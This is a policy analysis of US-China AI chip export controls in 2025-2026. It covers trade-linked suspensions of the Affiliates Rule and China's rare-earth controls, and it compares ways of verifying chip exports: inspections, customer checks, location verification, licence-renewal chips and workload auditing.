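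Chinese AI safety researchers have kept meeting their Western colleagues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, have brought prominent Chinese computer scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin together with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval. The participants already cared about AI safety, so they don't represent Chinese experts in general. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between the two countries were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks. She was referring to the whole rivalry, not only to chips.

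The public doesn't seem to put runaway AI first either. In the Center for International Security and Strategy's 2025 survey, 44% of respondents rated "technological blockade and decoupling" a high or very high threat to China, while 30% gave that rating to general or super AI out of control. A Chinese official who gave up access to chips in return for a safety agreement would therefore be accepting the threat that worries more people in order to reduce the other.

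The damage is clearest where safety cooperation would depend on the chips themselves. Many proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement involve confirming where chips are or what they are running. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the mere discussion of such a feature. They might accept a device that both countries had designed and could inspect, but are unlikely to accept one that Congress ordered to catch Chinese smugglers.

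## Easing controls as a trade concession

Much of the loosening since early 2025 has come out of trade talks. The United States eased export controls in return for Chinese concessions unrelated to how buyers in China would use the goods, such as licences to export rare earths or a promise to buy soybeans.

Under a conditional licence, a buyer keeps its access by behaving as promised, but a trade swap doesn't depend on the buyer's behaviour. A Chinese company could give everything it bought to the army, and the swap would still stand as long as China kept shipping magnets, although BIS might punish the company under other rules. A harmless washing-machine maker could also lose its American supplier if Beijing bought too few soybeans.

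Controls eased as part of trade negotiations can still come with conditions on a company's conduct. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and ZTE nearly collapsed. A month later, after an appeal from Xi Jinping, President Trump told the Commerce Department to find a way out of the ban and linked the decision to "the larger trade deal". Under the resulting terms, ZTE still had to pay $1 billion, replace its board and accept outside compliance monitors.

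The swaps of 2025 mostly lacked such terms. In late May BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after Chinese officials agreed in London to approve more rare-earth exports. Within two weeks, the US government promised to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip".

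### Why rare earths gave China leverage

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements with very similar chemistry. Most aren't especially scarce in the ground, but they are hard to separate from one another. Separation can take hundreds of rounds of treating dissolved ore with solvents, and it leaves a lot of toxic waste. Over several decades, other countries largely left that work to China. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it.

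Manufacturers use some rare earths in very strong magnets. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps a magnet strong when hot, as in an electric car's motor or a missile's steering system. The US Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, not counting magnets and the goods that contain them. That would buy about 425 AI servers at $400,000 each. But a carmaker can't finish a car that lacks one small magnet, and a new refinery takes years to build. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it ran short of magnets.

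China had begun to use this leverage the month before. Two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, to any country. It also restricted trade with some American companies.

### The exchange of autumn 2025

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025, during a truce over tariffs. Until then, exporters mainly had to check whether a customer's own name was on the Entity List, so a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary with another name. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). For example, the restrictions now applied to a parts maker if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 25%. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS,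 said that such "loopholes" had undermined national security.

The rule barely changed who could buy advanced AI chips, because every company headquartered in China already needed a licence for those. It mattered more for things that an unlisted Chinese company could otherwise buy freely, such as slower chips, software and many machine parts. Some of these help Chinese factories make their own chips.

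On 9 October China announced much wider export controls of its own in six notices, which Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists as numbers 55 to 58, 61 and 62. They covered five more rare earths, the equipment and know-how for processing them, synthetic diamond and other very hard materials, and some battery technology. The controls also applied abroad, so a Japanese company selling magnets made with Chinese dysprosium to a German carmaker would have needed Beijing's permission if the dysprosium made up as little as 0.1% of the magnets' value. Global Rift notes that the United States has long applied its own chip controls to foreign-made goods in this way. China promised to judge sales for use in advanced chipmaking case by case.

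China's commerce ministry cited the Affiliates Rule among its grievances and said it affected thousands of Chinese companies. But only nine days separated the two announcements, and eight of them were a national holiday, so Chinese officials had probably prepared the notices well before BIS acted, and the rule may have affected their timing more than their content.

Trump answered on 10 October with a threat to add 100% to tariffs on Chinese goods from 1 November and to restrict exports of "critical software". Negotiators worked out a settlement in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi approved it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The main terms were:

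- The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and dropped the threatened 100%.
- China suspended the six October notices for a year, promised broader licences for rare earths and agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year.
- Both sides suspended the fees they had begun charging each other's ships.

BIS's suspension notice mentions none of this and gives no reason for the change, stating only that BIS would continue to evaluate the security interests involved. Under the notice, the rule returns automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acts again. BIS expected the suspension to save exporters 245 licence applications over the year. That number is small compared with the thousands of affected companies, probably because most exporters who discover a listed owner abandon the sale instead of applying.

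The deal returned both countries' export controls to roughly where they had stood on 29 September. China kept its April licensing requirements. The White House had announced that broader licences would amount to a "de facto removal" of China's earlier controls, but according to Global Rift, in December 2026 exporters of the seven elements still needed a licence for each sale.

### What happened when the suspensions ran out

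Bessent announced a two-month extension of the US-China trade truce on 23 September 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng and a day before Xi's talks with Trump in Washington. Bessent told Fox News that they had explored "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The United States extended the truce even though Bessent said China was behind on a promise to buy farm goods other than soybeans, where it was on course.

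Both governments put the extension into law on 9 November. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the US part to the truce, but BIS again did not mention that link in its notice.

| Measure | First suspension ended | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
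| China's six notices of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's bans on dealings with 27 US companies, from April 2025 | November 2026 | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| China's ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 27 November 2026 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | Never suspended | In force |
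| China's ban on sales of dual-use goods to the US military | Never suspended | In force |
| US controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Outside the exchange | In force |

The 27 companies are on two Chinese lists. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) covers one, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) covers the other. Chinese companies must still apply for permission to deal with companies on either list, so the suspension replaced a ban with licensing.

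Besides rare earths, China dominates the supply of gallium, germanium and antimony, which makers of chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition need. China banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. The part of that order aimed at American military users has stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

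During the truce, both sides added measures that the agreement did not name. In June 2026 the Pentagon added more Chinese companies, including makers of electric vehicles and robots, to its list of firms it considers linked to the Chinese military. On 22 June China barred sales of dual-use goods to ten American companies and excluded 46 from government purchasing (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*). The ten included USA Rare Earth and MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States. Washington had invested in both to reduce its dependence on China. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) describes China's response as largely symbolic and cites an analyst who thought Beijing had chosen targets that would hurt a little without upsetting the relationship.

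### Chips at the leaders' meetings

Chips have come up repeatedly around these meetings, but governments have published almost nothing about what either side asked for. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. The request was well chosen, since memory is what Huawei lacks most. The United States has not granted it.

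Before meeting Xi in Busan, Trump said he would probably discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with him. Afterwards he said they had talked about chips but not Blackwell, and that China would speak to Nvidia directly. Five weeks later he announced that Nvidia could sell the older H200 to China, although the published terms of the Busan deal did not include this.

Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026. The Beijing summit in May set up a Board of Trade and a similar body for investment. According to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026), the Washington meeting in September added talks on reciprocal tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal and plans for communication about AI. Bessent had also discussed a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Ng's summary of the first two meetings' results includes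 the trade bodies, the AI talks and the longer truce, but no change to the chip controls. A consultant Ng interviewed suggested that the leaders preferred farm trade because it is easier, and that early successes could build trust.

The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, came three days after BIS released the remote-access rule. The timing was awkward for the hosts because BIS announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, the Associated Press noted. The two leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The summit brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), and Washington kept the rule.

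AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi had improved his standing in the world. On chips, though, Xi hadn't visibly gained much either. The trade bodies and communiqués left the limits on Blackwell and memory unchanged, and he also faced a new limit on renting.

### Beijing's answer to the remote-access rule

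Chinese officials treated the rule as a breach of the truce. The foreign ministry said it ran counter to "common understandings" between the two sides, Xinhua reported. The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from an important consensus between the two leaders, according to a statement carried by the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. But the terms published after Busan list specific measures and contain no promise to stop issuing new controls. If the leaders made such a promise in private, neither government has published it.

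Stuttaford suggested that Beijing might retaliate with rare earths, but by early December Beijing had announced none of the countermeasures it had threatened. On 24 November, eight days after the rule's release, it instead extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. A researcher at a commerce ministry institute told Global Times that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

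Garcia Herrero's explanation is that Beijing sees Trump as its best chance of stopping further rules. She told China Money Network that Xi's side needed to negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the two leaders meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Retaliating in November would have helped those members' opponents in Washington. Beijing may also be saving its response for January, when it can threaten to let the rare-earth suspension lapse.

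### Whether security controls should be for sale

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in September 2026 that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A White House spokesman replied that the administration had the most rigorous controls in modern history. Both were partly right, because in 2025 and 2026 the administration traded away some controls and tightened others, sometimes within the same few months.

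Critics are wrong to infer that a government willing to trade away a security control never needed it for security, because governments give up things of real value for things they value more. The magnets China withheld also go into American weapons, so trading export controls for them could improve US security on balance. But the 2025 trade is harder to defend on security grounds, because China kept its ban on sales to the American military and the relief went mainly to civilian industry. In September BIS called subsidiaries a dangerous loophole, but in November it reopened the loophole for a year without explaining why that would be safe.

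The administration's handling of the H20 is harder to defend. It stopped sales of the chip on security grounds in April 2025, but by July officials were describing the chip as a bargaining tool. This gave people reason to doubt the security rationale, including the Chinese writers who regard it as a pretext. It also matters to allies. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict their own companies' sales of chipmaking machines partly because Washington tells them the danger is serious, and Washington will find that harder to argue if it may trade away its own controls for soybean purchases.

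The same test casts doubt on China's justification for its controls. Chinese officials say that their mineral controls protect national security, yet they suspended the six notices for almost exactly as long as the United States suspended its rule. Each government kept the controls that mattered most to it. The United States kept those on advanced chips and the machines that make them, while China kept the April licences and the ban on military buyers. The 2025 exchange therefore shows that some controls were negotiable, but not that all of them were.

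The critics' other claim, that concessions invite more pressure, fits the events of 2025 well. China restricted seven rare earths in April, and by July it had won back access to chip-design software and a promise of access to the H20 chip. In October it announced much broader restrictions, as a government would if it had learned that the tactic worked, and won the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

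The following year fits less well with the idea that Beijing learned from Busan that it could always extract more. If it had, it should have threatened to cut off rare earths within days of the remote-access rule and answered the June blacklist with something harsher than a largely symbolic reply. One possible reason it didn't is that China has more to lose from using the threat than it did at first. Every interruption gives other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries, much as American chip controls gave Huawei customers. But two and a half weeks without retaliation is too short to settle the matter.

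Supporters of trading controls for concessions argue that unused leverage is wasted. The Affiliates Rule is weak evidence for this. In exchange for its suspension, China suspended controls that had not existed when BIS published the rule, so on export controls the United States ended up about where it started. China's soybean purchases helped American farmers, but Washington also cut tariffs to get them. The administration was right to suspend the rule rather than repeal it, because BIS can bring it back and so can use the same leverage each time the deadline approaches.

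If the United States let China buy 100,000 Blackwell chips in return for a year of freely available rare earths, China could restore its rare earth controls after the year and keep the chips. The United States would then have little left to bargain with. American companies could stockpile magnets in the meantime, but factories would use these up, while the chips would keep working for years. A fair swap would need some way to balance this, perhaps by renting China the computing power and keeping the chips outside the country.

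A more modest argument, based on mutual dependence, is that both countries do better by holding back because each can stop factories or data centres in the other. The renewals support this. Both governments extended their suspensions on the same day and to the same date, just after the US midterm elections and despite a quarrel over farm purchases. But the restraint has applied only to the measures named in the deal. Outside it, the Pentagon expanded its blacklist, China listed ten more American companies and BIS targeted rented chips.

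A trade bargain over export controls can keep both countries' controls from escalating for a few months at a time. But it doesn't give BIS any information about who is using American chips or for what, and it makes the rules for exporters depend on how the rest of the relationship is going. According to Roll Call, Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to set AI export policy in legislation, which would take much of it out of trade negotiations. If neither government acts by 10 January 2027, the Affiliates Rule and China's six notices will both come back into force.

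## What counts as a verified assurance

An assurance is a promise by a buyer or government about where chips will be, who will use them or what for. It is verified if the other side can check it by inspection, records or technical means. Unlike a trade bargain, a conditional sale depends on information about who is using the chips, because BIS can't punish a breach it doesn't know about. Much of the debate blurs the difference between a promise and a verified assurance, so a letter from a Chinese executive and a coded reply from a chip can both be called "safeguards".

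### Four grades of assurance

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai buys 1,000 H200s and promises to keep them in one data centre. It can back up that promise in four ways.

The weakest assurance is a plain promise, such as a letter from the buyer's chairman. If the chips later move, the seller probably won't find out, and may have no legal claim if it does.

In a signed certificate, the buyer names the site, the users and the purpose, and BIS can penalise false statements. For some exports, American companies also need an End-User Statement from China's commerce ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. But these documents show BIS only what the buyer and the ministry chose to write down. They are most useful later, when someone learns the truth from another source and can check them against it.

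An outside check is done by someone other than the buyer. For example, an officer reads serial numbers, an auditor reviews billing records, or a remote computer measures how long the chips take to respond. The check's value depends on how independent the inspector is and how much the buyer lets them see.

The strongest grade of assurance is a technical limit that works whether or not the buyer is honest, such as a chip that stops running unless its permission is renewed. But the buyer then has to trust whoever designed the limit and any government with power over them, and this is the starting point for most Chinese objections.

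Only outside checks and technical limits produce a verified assurance. Certificates still help because, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

### What a seller might want assured

A seller, or the government licensing the sale, might want to know where the chips are, how many there are, who uses them, what for, and what leaves the data centre. Location and number are the easiest to establish because the chips sit in large, traceable machines. An eight-chip AI server weighs about 130 kilograms and has a serial number, and 1,000 H200s fill 125 such servers. It is harder to establish who uses the chips, since a user may be only a name on an account.

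Tracking what leaves a data centre is harder still. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send out of the building in about 13 minutes. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, the H200 rule bars users from passing on the weights of models they train to anyone not already disclosed to BIS. A data centre can slow outgoing transfers by limiting its connection. At 10 megabits per second, the same file would take nine days to send, and Anthropic announced limits of this kind for its own systems in 2025. Such limits protect an operator from theft, but they would constrain an operator that wanted to send the file itself only if an outsider controlled the connection.

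No method covers all five points:

| Method | Where | How many | Who | What for | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by officials | Yes, on the day | Yes, on the day | The operator | Little | No |
| Validated end-user status | Reports and visits | Reports and visits | The operator and declared customers | Declared use | Declared safeguards |
| Customer checks | No | No | Yes, if ownership records are honest | Declared use | No |
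| Location check | Within a radius | Only chips that answer | No | No | No |
| Renewed permission to run | Only with a location check | Chips that seek renewal | No | No | No |
| Workload verification | No | Roughly | No | Type of calculation | No |

### Visits by American officials

BIS's export control officers visit some foreign buyers before BIS grants a licence and others after delivery. On visits after delivery, they check that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as stated.

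Under a 2004 arrangement, China's commerce ministry has to approve each visit. As of 2024, officers also had to complete visits in China within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries they had up to five years. An AI chip can easily work for five years, so the Chinese window covers about a tenth of that time.

The ministry has at times not approved visits. Before October 2022, it had allowed none for more than two years, a BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Under the policy BIS set that month, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, which makes American suppliers more cautious. After 60 more days, BIS can move the company to the much harsher Entity List. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified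 List at the same time, including YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory.

The threat worked quickly. Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese companies were contacting American officials to ask for checks, and BIS completed more than 130 in the following year. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, cautioned in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) that the ministry had become more forthcoming but that this was not its first such change of attitude. The policy relies on companies that want American goods and can press their own government, so it would work less well on a company that Beijing was already telling to buy Chinese chips.

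American failings matter too. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 post-delivery checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. There were 9.3 million exports in that period, so BIS approved one check for about every 14,600. (The total includes 168 approved in the two years to September 2021, when Beijing was blocking visits. Approval doesn't mean that a visit took place, and the count includes Hong Kong.)

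Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's records months or years later, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases, BIS had not put a company with an unsatisfactory result on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the software couldn't send reminders. BIS objected that visits are only one part of its enforcement, but it accepted the recommendations. The audit covers goods of every kind and ends before the H200 licences, so it shows how well BIS follows up its checks but doesn't show how chip buyers behave.

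The low rate of visits matters less because most exports are harmless and BIS picks out the risky ones. Inside a data centre, a small sample can also be enough if the inspector chooses it at random. If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 30 random serial numbers has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one missing, whether the building should hold 1,000 chips or 100,000.

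That calculation assumes that the equipment inspectors see is real. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Supermicro, who allegedly had non-working replica servers set up to deceive inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. They recommend that inspectors confirm the machines run. A visit also gives officials no evidence of what happens to the equipment afterward.

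Visits are the most mature method and among those that take the most staff time. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short of resources. They suggest cheaper substitutes, such as live video tours directed by an auditor, though AI-generated video is a growing risk. BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and ask owners to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study), so removing a few more should be manageable. This might work in Malaysia, but in China it would need the agreement of a ministry that has often refused ordinary visits.

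### Validated end users

BIS set up the validated end-user programme in 2007, with China in mind, to approve buyers in advance. A company listed its sites and the goods it wanted, and agreed to keep records and accept visits.

Approval shows that a company satisfied American officials at the time. SMIC was one of the first five companies approved in China, in 2007, but in December 2020 BIS put it on the Entity List over its links to China's military industry. Thirteen years is a long time to rely on an approval, even though both decisions may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

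More recent holders in China included factories owned by Samsung and SK Hynix. Their status has expired and BIS now gives them annual licences, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl. Annual licences let officials review the arrangement every year, but they also create uncertainty for the factories.

The 2024 data-centre version has stricter requirements. Operators must meet strict physical security and cybersecurity standards before any chips arrive, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Avellar and Grunewald note that operators must also keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. If BIS compares those reports with what officers find on visits, it has fairly strong assurance about where the chips are and how many there are. BIS still relies mostly on the operator's word for information about customers.

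The operator bears most of the cost, in guards, secure networks and compliance staff. The programme exists in law, but BIS designed the data-centre version for countries other than China. Extending it to a Chinese operator would require a new rule and a much better arrangement for visits.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Export lawyers have borrowed the term "know your customer" from banks, which have long had to establish who their customers are. A cloud company collects a client's legal name, registration number, owners, directors and intended use, then compares the names with US restricted-party lists. BIS's remote-access rule depends on these checks because an operator can't tell whether its data centre has crossed the rule's threshold without knowing which customers have Chinese parent companies.

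Such a check can show that a customer exists and that its declared owners are not on a list, but not whether the customer is renting on someone else's behalf. Anthropic's accusation that Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests how easily small customers can avoid detection. A customer renting 758 H200s is easier to examine because a deal of that size involves contracts, deposits and engineers.

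The main costs of thorough customer checks are staff and subscriptions to ownership databases, and many exporters already pay for both. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as established and moderately effective. Another common method is to compare a client's declared use with its line of business. They rate this method as weak because a front company can choose a line of business that fits the declared use.

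A cloud company checking its own paying customers also has a reason not to look too hard. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want outside auditors, accredited by BIS, to review the checks. No accreditation scheme exists yet. The same auditors could add up how much computing each customer has used, with a formula that needs only billing and performance records:

calculations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

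A customer using 1,000 H200s for 30 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed would perform about 10²⁴ calculations (989.5 trillion per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds × 1,000 chips). That is 1% of the 10²⁶ at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control models. An auditor can therefore rule out a very large training run without seeing the customer's data, unless the customer has spread the work over several cloud companies that don't compare records.

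### Location verification

Many recent AI chips hold a secret key that they can use to prove their identity. To check a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay can be used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds:

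maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. Even along a straight fibre, the round trip would take 3,800 × 2 ÷ 200 = 38 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Shanghai. A cautious inspector might raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres to allow for radio links and newer kinds of fibre, which carry signals at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province, is still almost 2,000 kilometres away. Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are both within the stricter limit, so the chip could be in either.

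The test can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server, but not that it is farther away. A reply that takes 50 milliseconds might come from Shanghai, or from a Singapore suburb over a congested network. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald as saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be. Each server's reply time defines a circle that must contain the chip, so with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

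Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border, and ordinary network delays alone can take that long. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

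The location calculation doesn't show who is using the chips. An engineer in Shanghai can log in to a server in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, start a training run and collect the finished model a month later. The chips would still respond to the Singapore server quickly enough to pass every location test. These tests address smuggling, but controlling remote access requires checks on customers.

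They are also of little use for chips that BIS has licensed for sale in China. The test is designed to rule out China as a chip's location, but these chips are already there, so it could at most reveal that a chip had moved some distance within the country.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy about 31 AI servers at $400,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, but they say all their ratings are judgements, not test results. Their institute has also promoted the idea for years.

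The location test has weaknesses. A chip in a crate can't respond, so the test misses anything that happens between the factory and the data centre. Someone who controls the network may be able to distort the timings, and someone with physical access to the chip might extract its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising chips by small physical differences instead of a stored key. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A register of where each chip should be would help with several of these problems, because a chip that stopped responding would then be noticed.

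In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reported. The claim of infeasibility is now hard to defend, since researchers have demonstrated the basic method on H100s and Nvidia has moved to require tracking software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. The announcement came as Jensen Huang, by then back as chief executive, prepared to answer questions in Congress, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

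It is fairer to call the software untested. Voltgrid News reports that it covers 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Voltgrid also reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. Nobody has yet published a large trial against people seriously trying to cheat.

### Chips that need renewed permission to run

A location check can reveal a breach but can't stop it. Some researchers want chips that would stop by themselves. James Petrie proposed one design in 2024, called "offline licensing". The chip tracks how much it has run and, when it reaches its allowance, slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence. The licence is a short coded message that only the licensing authority can produce and that works only on that chip. The owner could load it from a memory stick, so the chip would never need an internet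 connection.

A working system of this kind would make smuggled chips far less valuable, since their permission would expire within months. It would also give the seller's government leverage over chips already delivered, because it could stop issuing the permission they need every three months.

But renewing a licence doesn't show who is using the chip or why, so the authority needs other evidence to decide whether to renew. If it also checked each chip's location, it could at least refuse to renew licences for chips that had left the agreed country.

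Parts of such a scheme already exist in commercial products. Intel has sold server processors with dormant features that customers pay to switch on. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that AI chips already contained much of what the scheme needs, but that manufacturers would have to make it far more resistant to tampering. That would be hard when the chip's owner has physical possession of it and a government's backing. No major designer is publicly known to sell an AI chip that needs a government's continuing permission to run.

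Running costs would probably be small, but a mistake could do enormous harm. If the authority lost its keys or its computers failed on renewal day, hospitals and banks could lose service along with everyone else. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited permission.

### Working out what a cluster is computing

The most ambitious research is on ways to determine what a group of chips is doing. One approach is to measure their power use and network traffic from outside. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange results in regular bursts, which show up in both measurements. Chips answering customers' questions work more independently, and their load rises and falls with demand.

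This distinction is becoming less useful. Developers now do much of their training by having a model produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. Producing those answers looks a lot like serving customers.

Another approach is to check the calculations themselves. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model during training. The developer would keep a log of the data and settings it used. An inspector would choose a short stretch of the log at random, repeat that part of the training and see whether the result matched the saved record. A match would be good evidence that the log was true, and the check would use a small fraction of the computing power needed for the original training.

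Repeating a logged training run could prove far more than power readings can, including how large the model was and what data went into it. It would also expose what companies most want to hide, so the repeat would have to run on machines that both sides trusted. Rounding differences between chips can make even a faithful repeat give slightly different results. The inspector also has to be sure that the log covers all the chips.

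None of this is ready for use in a licence. Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be working in about a year, and none of the ten they list identifies the type of computation directly. Even a method that did so perfectly would have trouble establishing the computation's purpose, because a program that finds ships in satellite photographs does much the same arithmetic for a fishing regulator as for a navy.

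### A known building with a military customer

A Chinese cloud company could install 2,000 licensed H200s in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, at a public address, and never move them. One of its 300 customers could still be a contractor that writes software for the Chinese navy.

American officers visit and find 250 working servers with the right serial numbers. The chips respond to a nearby landmark server quickly enough to confirm their location, and if they need permission to run, they request it on schedule. Every assurance about their location and number is true and verified, even though the contractor is using the chips.

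A customer check would catch the contractor if it opened an account in its own name and that name was on an American list. If it used a subsidiary or reseller, the cloud company would have to trace the ownership. This is a realistic worry, because the defence-linked institutions in Kondi's procurement records got their chips through intermediaries.

An outside auditor would have less reason to overlook violations but would need the customer records. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Private investigators also face risks. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that does background checks on business partners, and detained five of its Chinese staff.

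If BIS did find out about the contractor, it could refuse to renew permission for the chips. But unless the cloud company kept the contractor's work on separate chips, refusing would also cut off 299 other customers. The company would know that BIS might hesitate to do this.

How serious the failure is depends on the terms of the licence. An auditor with access to ownership and billing records can check reasonably well that no listed military company is a customer, but no method available in 2026 can verify that no calculation in the building helps the armed forces. The contractor might be using its account for payroll, while an apparently civilian customer trains a model that the navy later downloads. It would be more honest to write only the narrower condition into licences and let officials decide whether it is enough.

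### The back-door objection and possible answers

Chinese regulators cited concerns about tracking and remote shutdown when they summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025. Whether the objection is right depends on the feature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two designs for location checks. In one, an outside authority learns where the chip is and decides what to do. In the other, the chip works out its own location and restricts itself if it is in a forbidden place. Location reports alone give a foreign government some intelligence about Chinese data centres, but a chip that can restrict itself or needs renewed permission gives that government a way to stop them. To the chip's owner that is a kill switch, and Beijing will still object to it if it is called something else.

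Nvidia's warning about hackers also applies to a shutdown mechanism that the buyer knows about and has agreed to. The company said there was no such thing as a good "secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A disclosed mechanism isn't secret, but hackers could still attack it.

One proposed answer is to publish the design. OpenTitan, a project backed by Google among others, has published the full design of a security chip. If the design of a location-checking circuit were published too, Chinese engineers could check that it did nothing else. They would then have to confirm that the factory had built the published design, which is very hard with billions of transistors. Buyers could choose a few chips at random, as with serial numbers, and take them apart, but this would destroy the chips.

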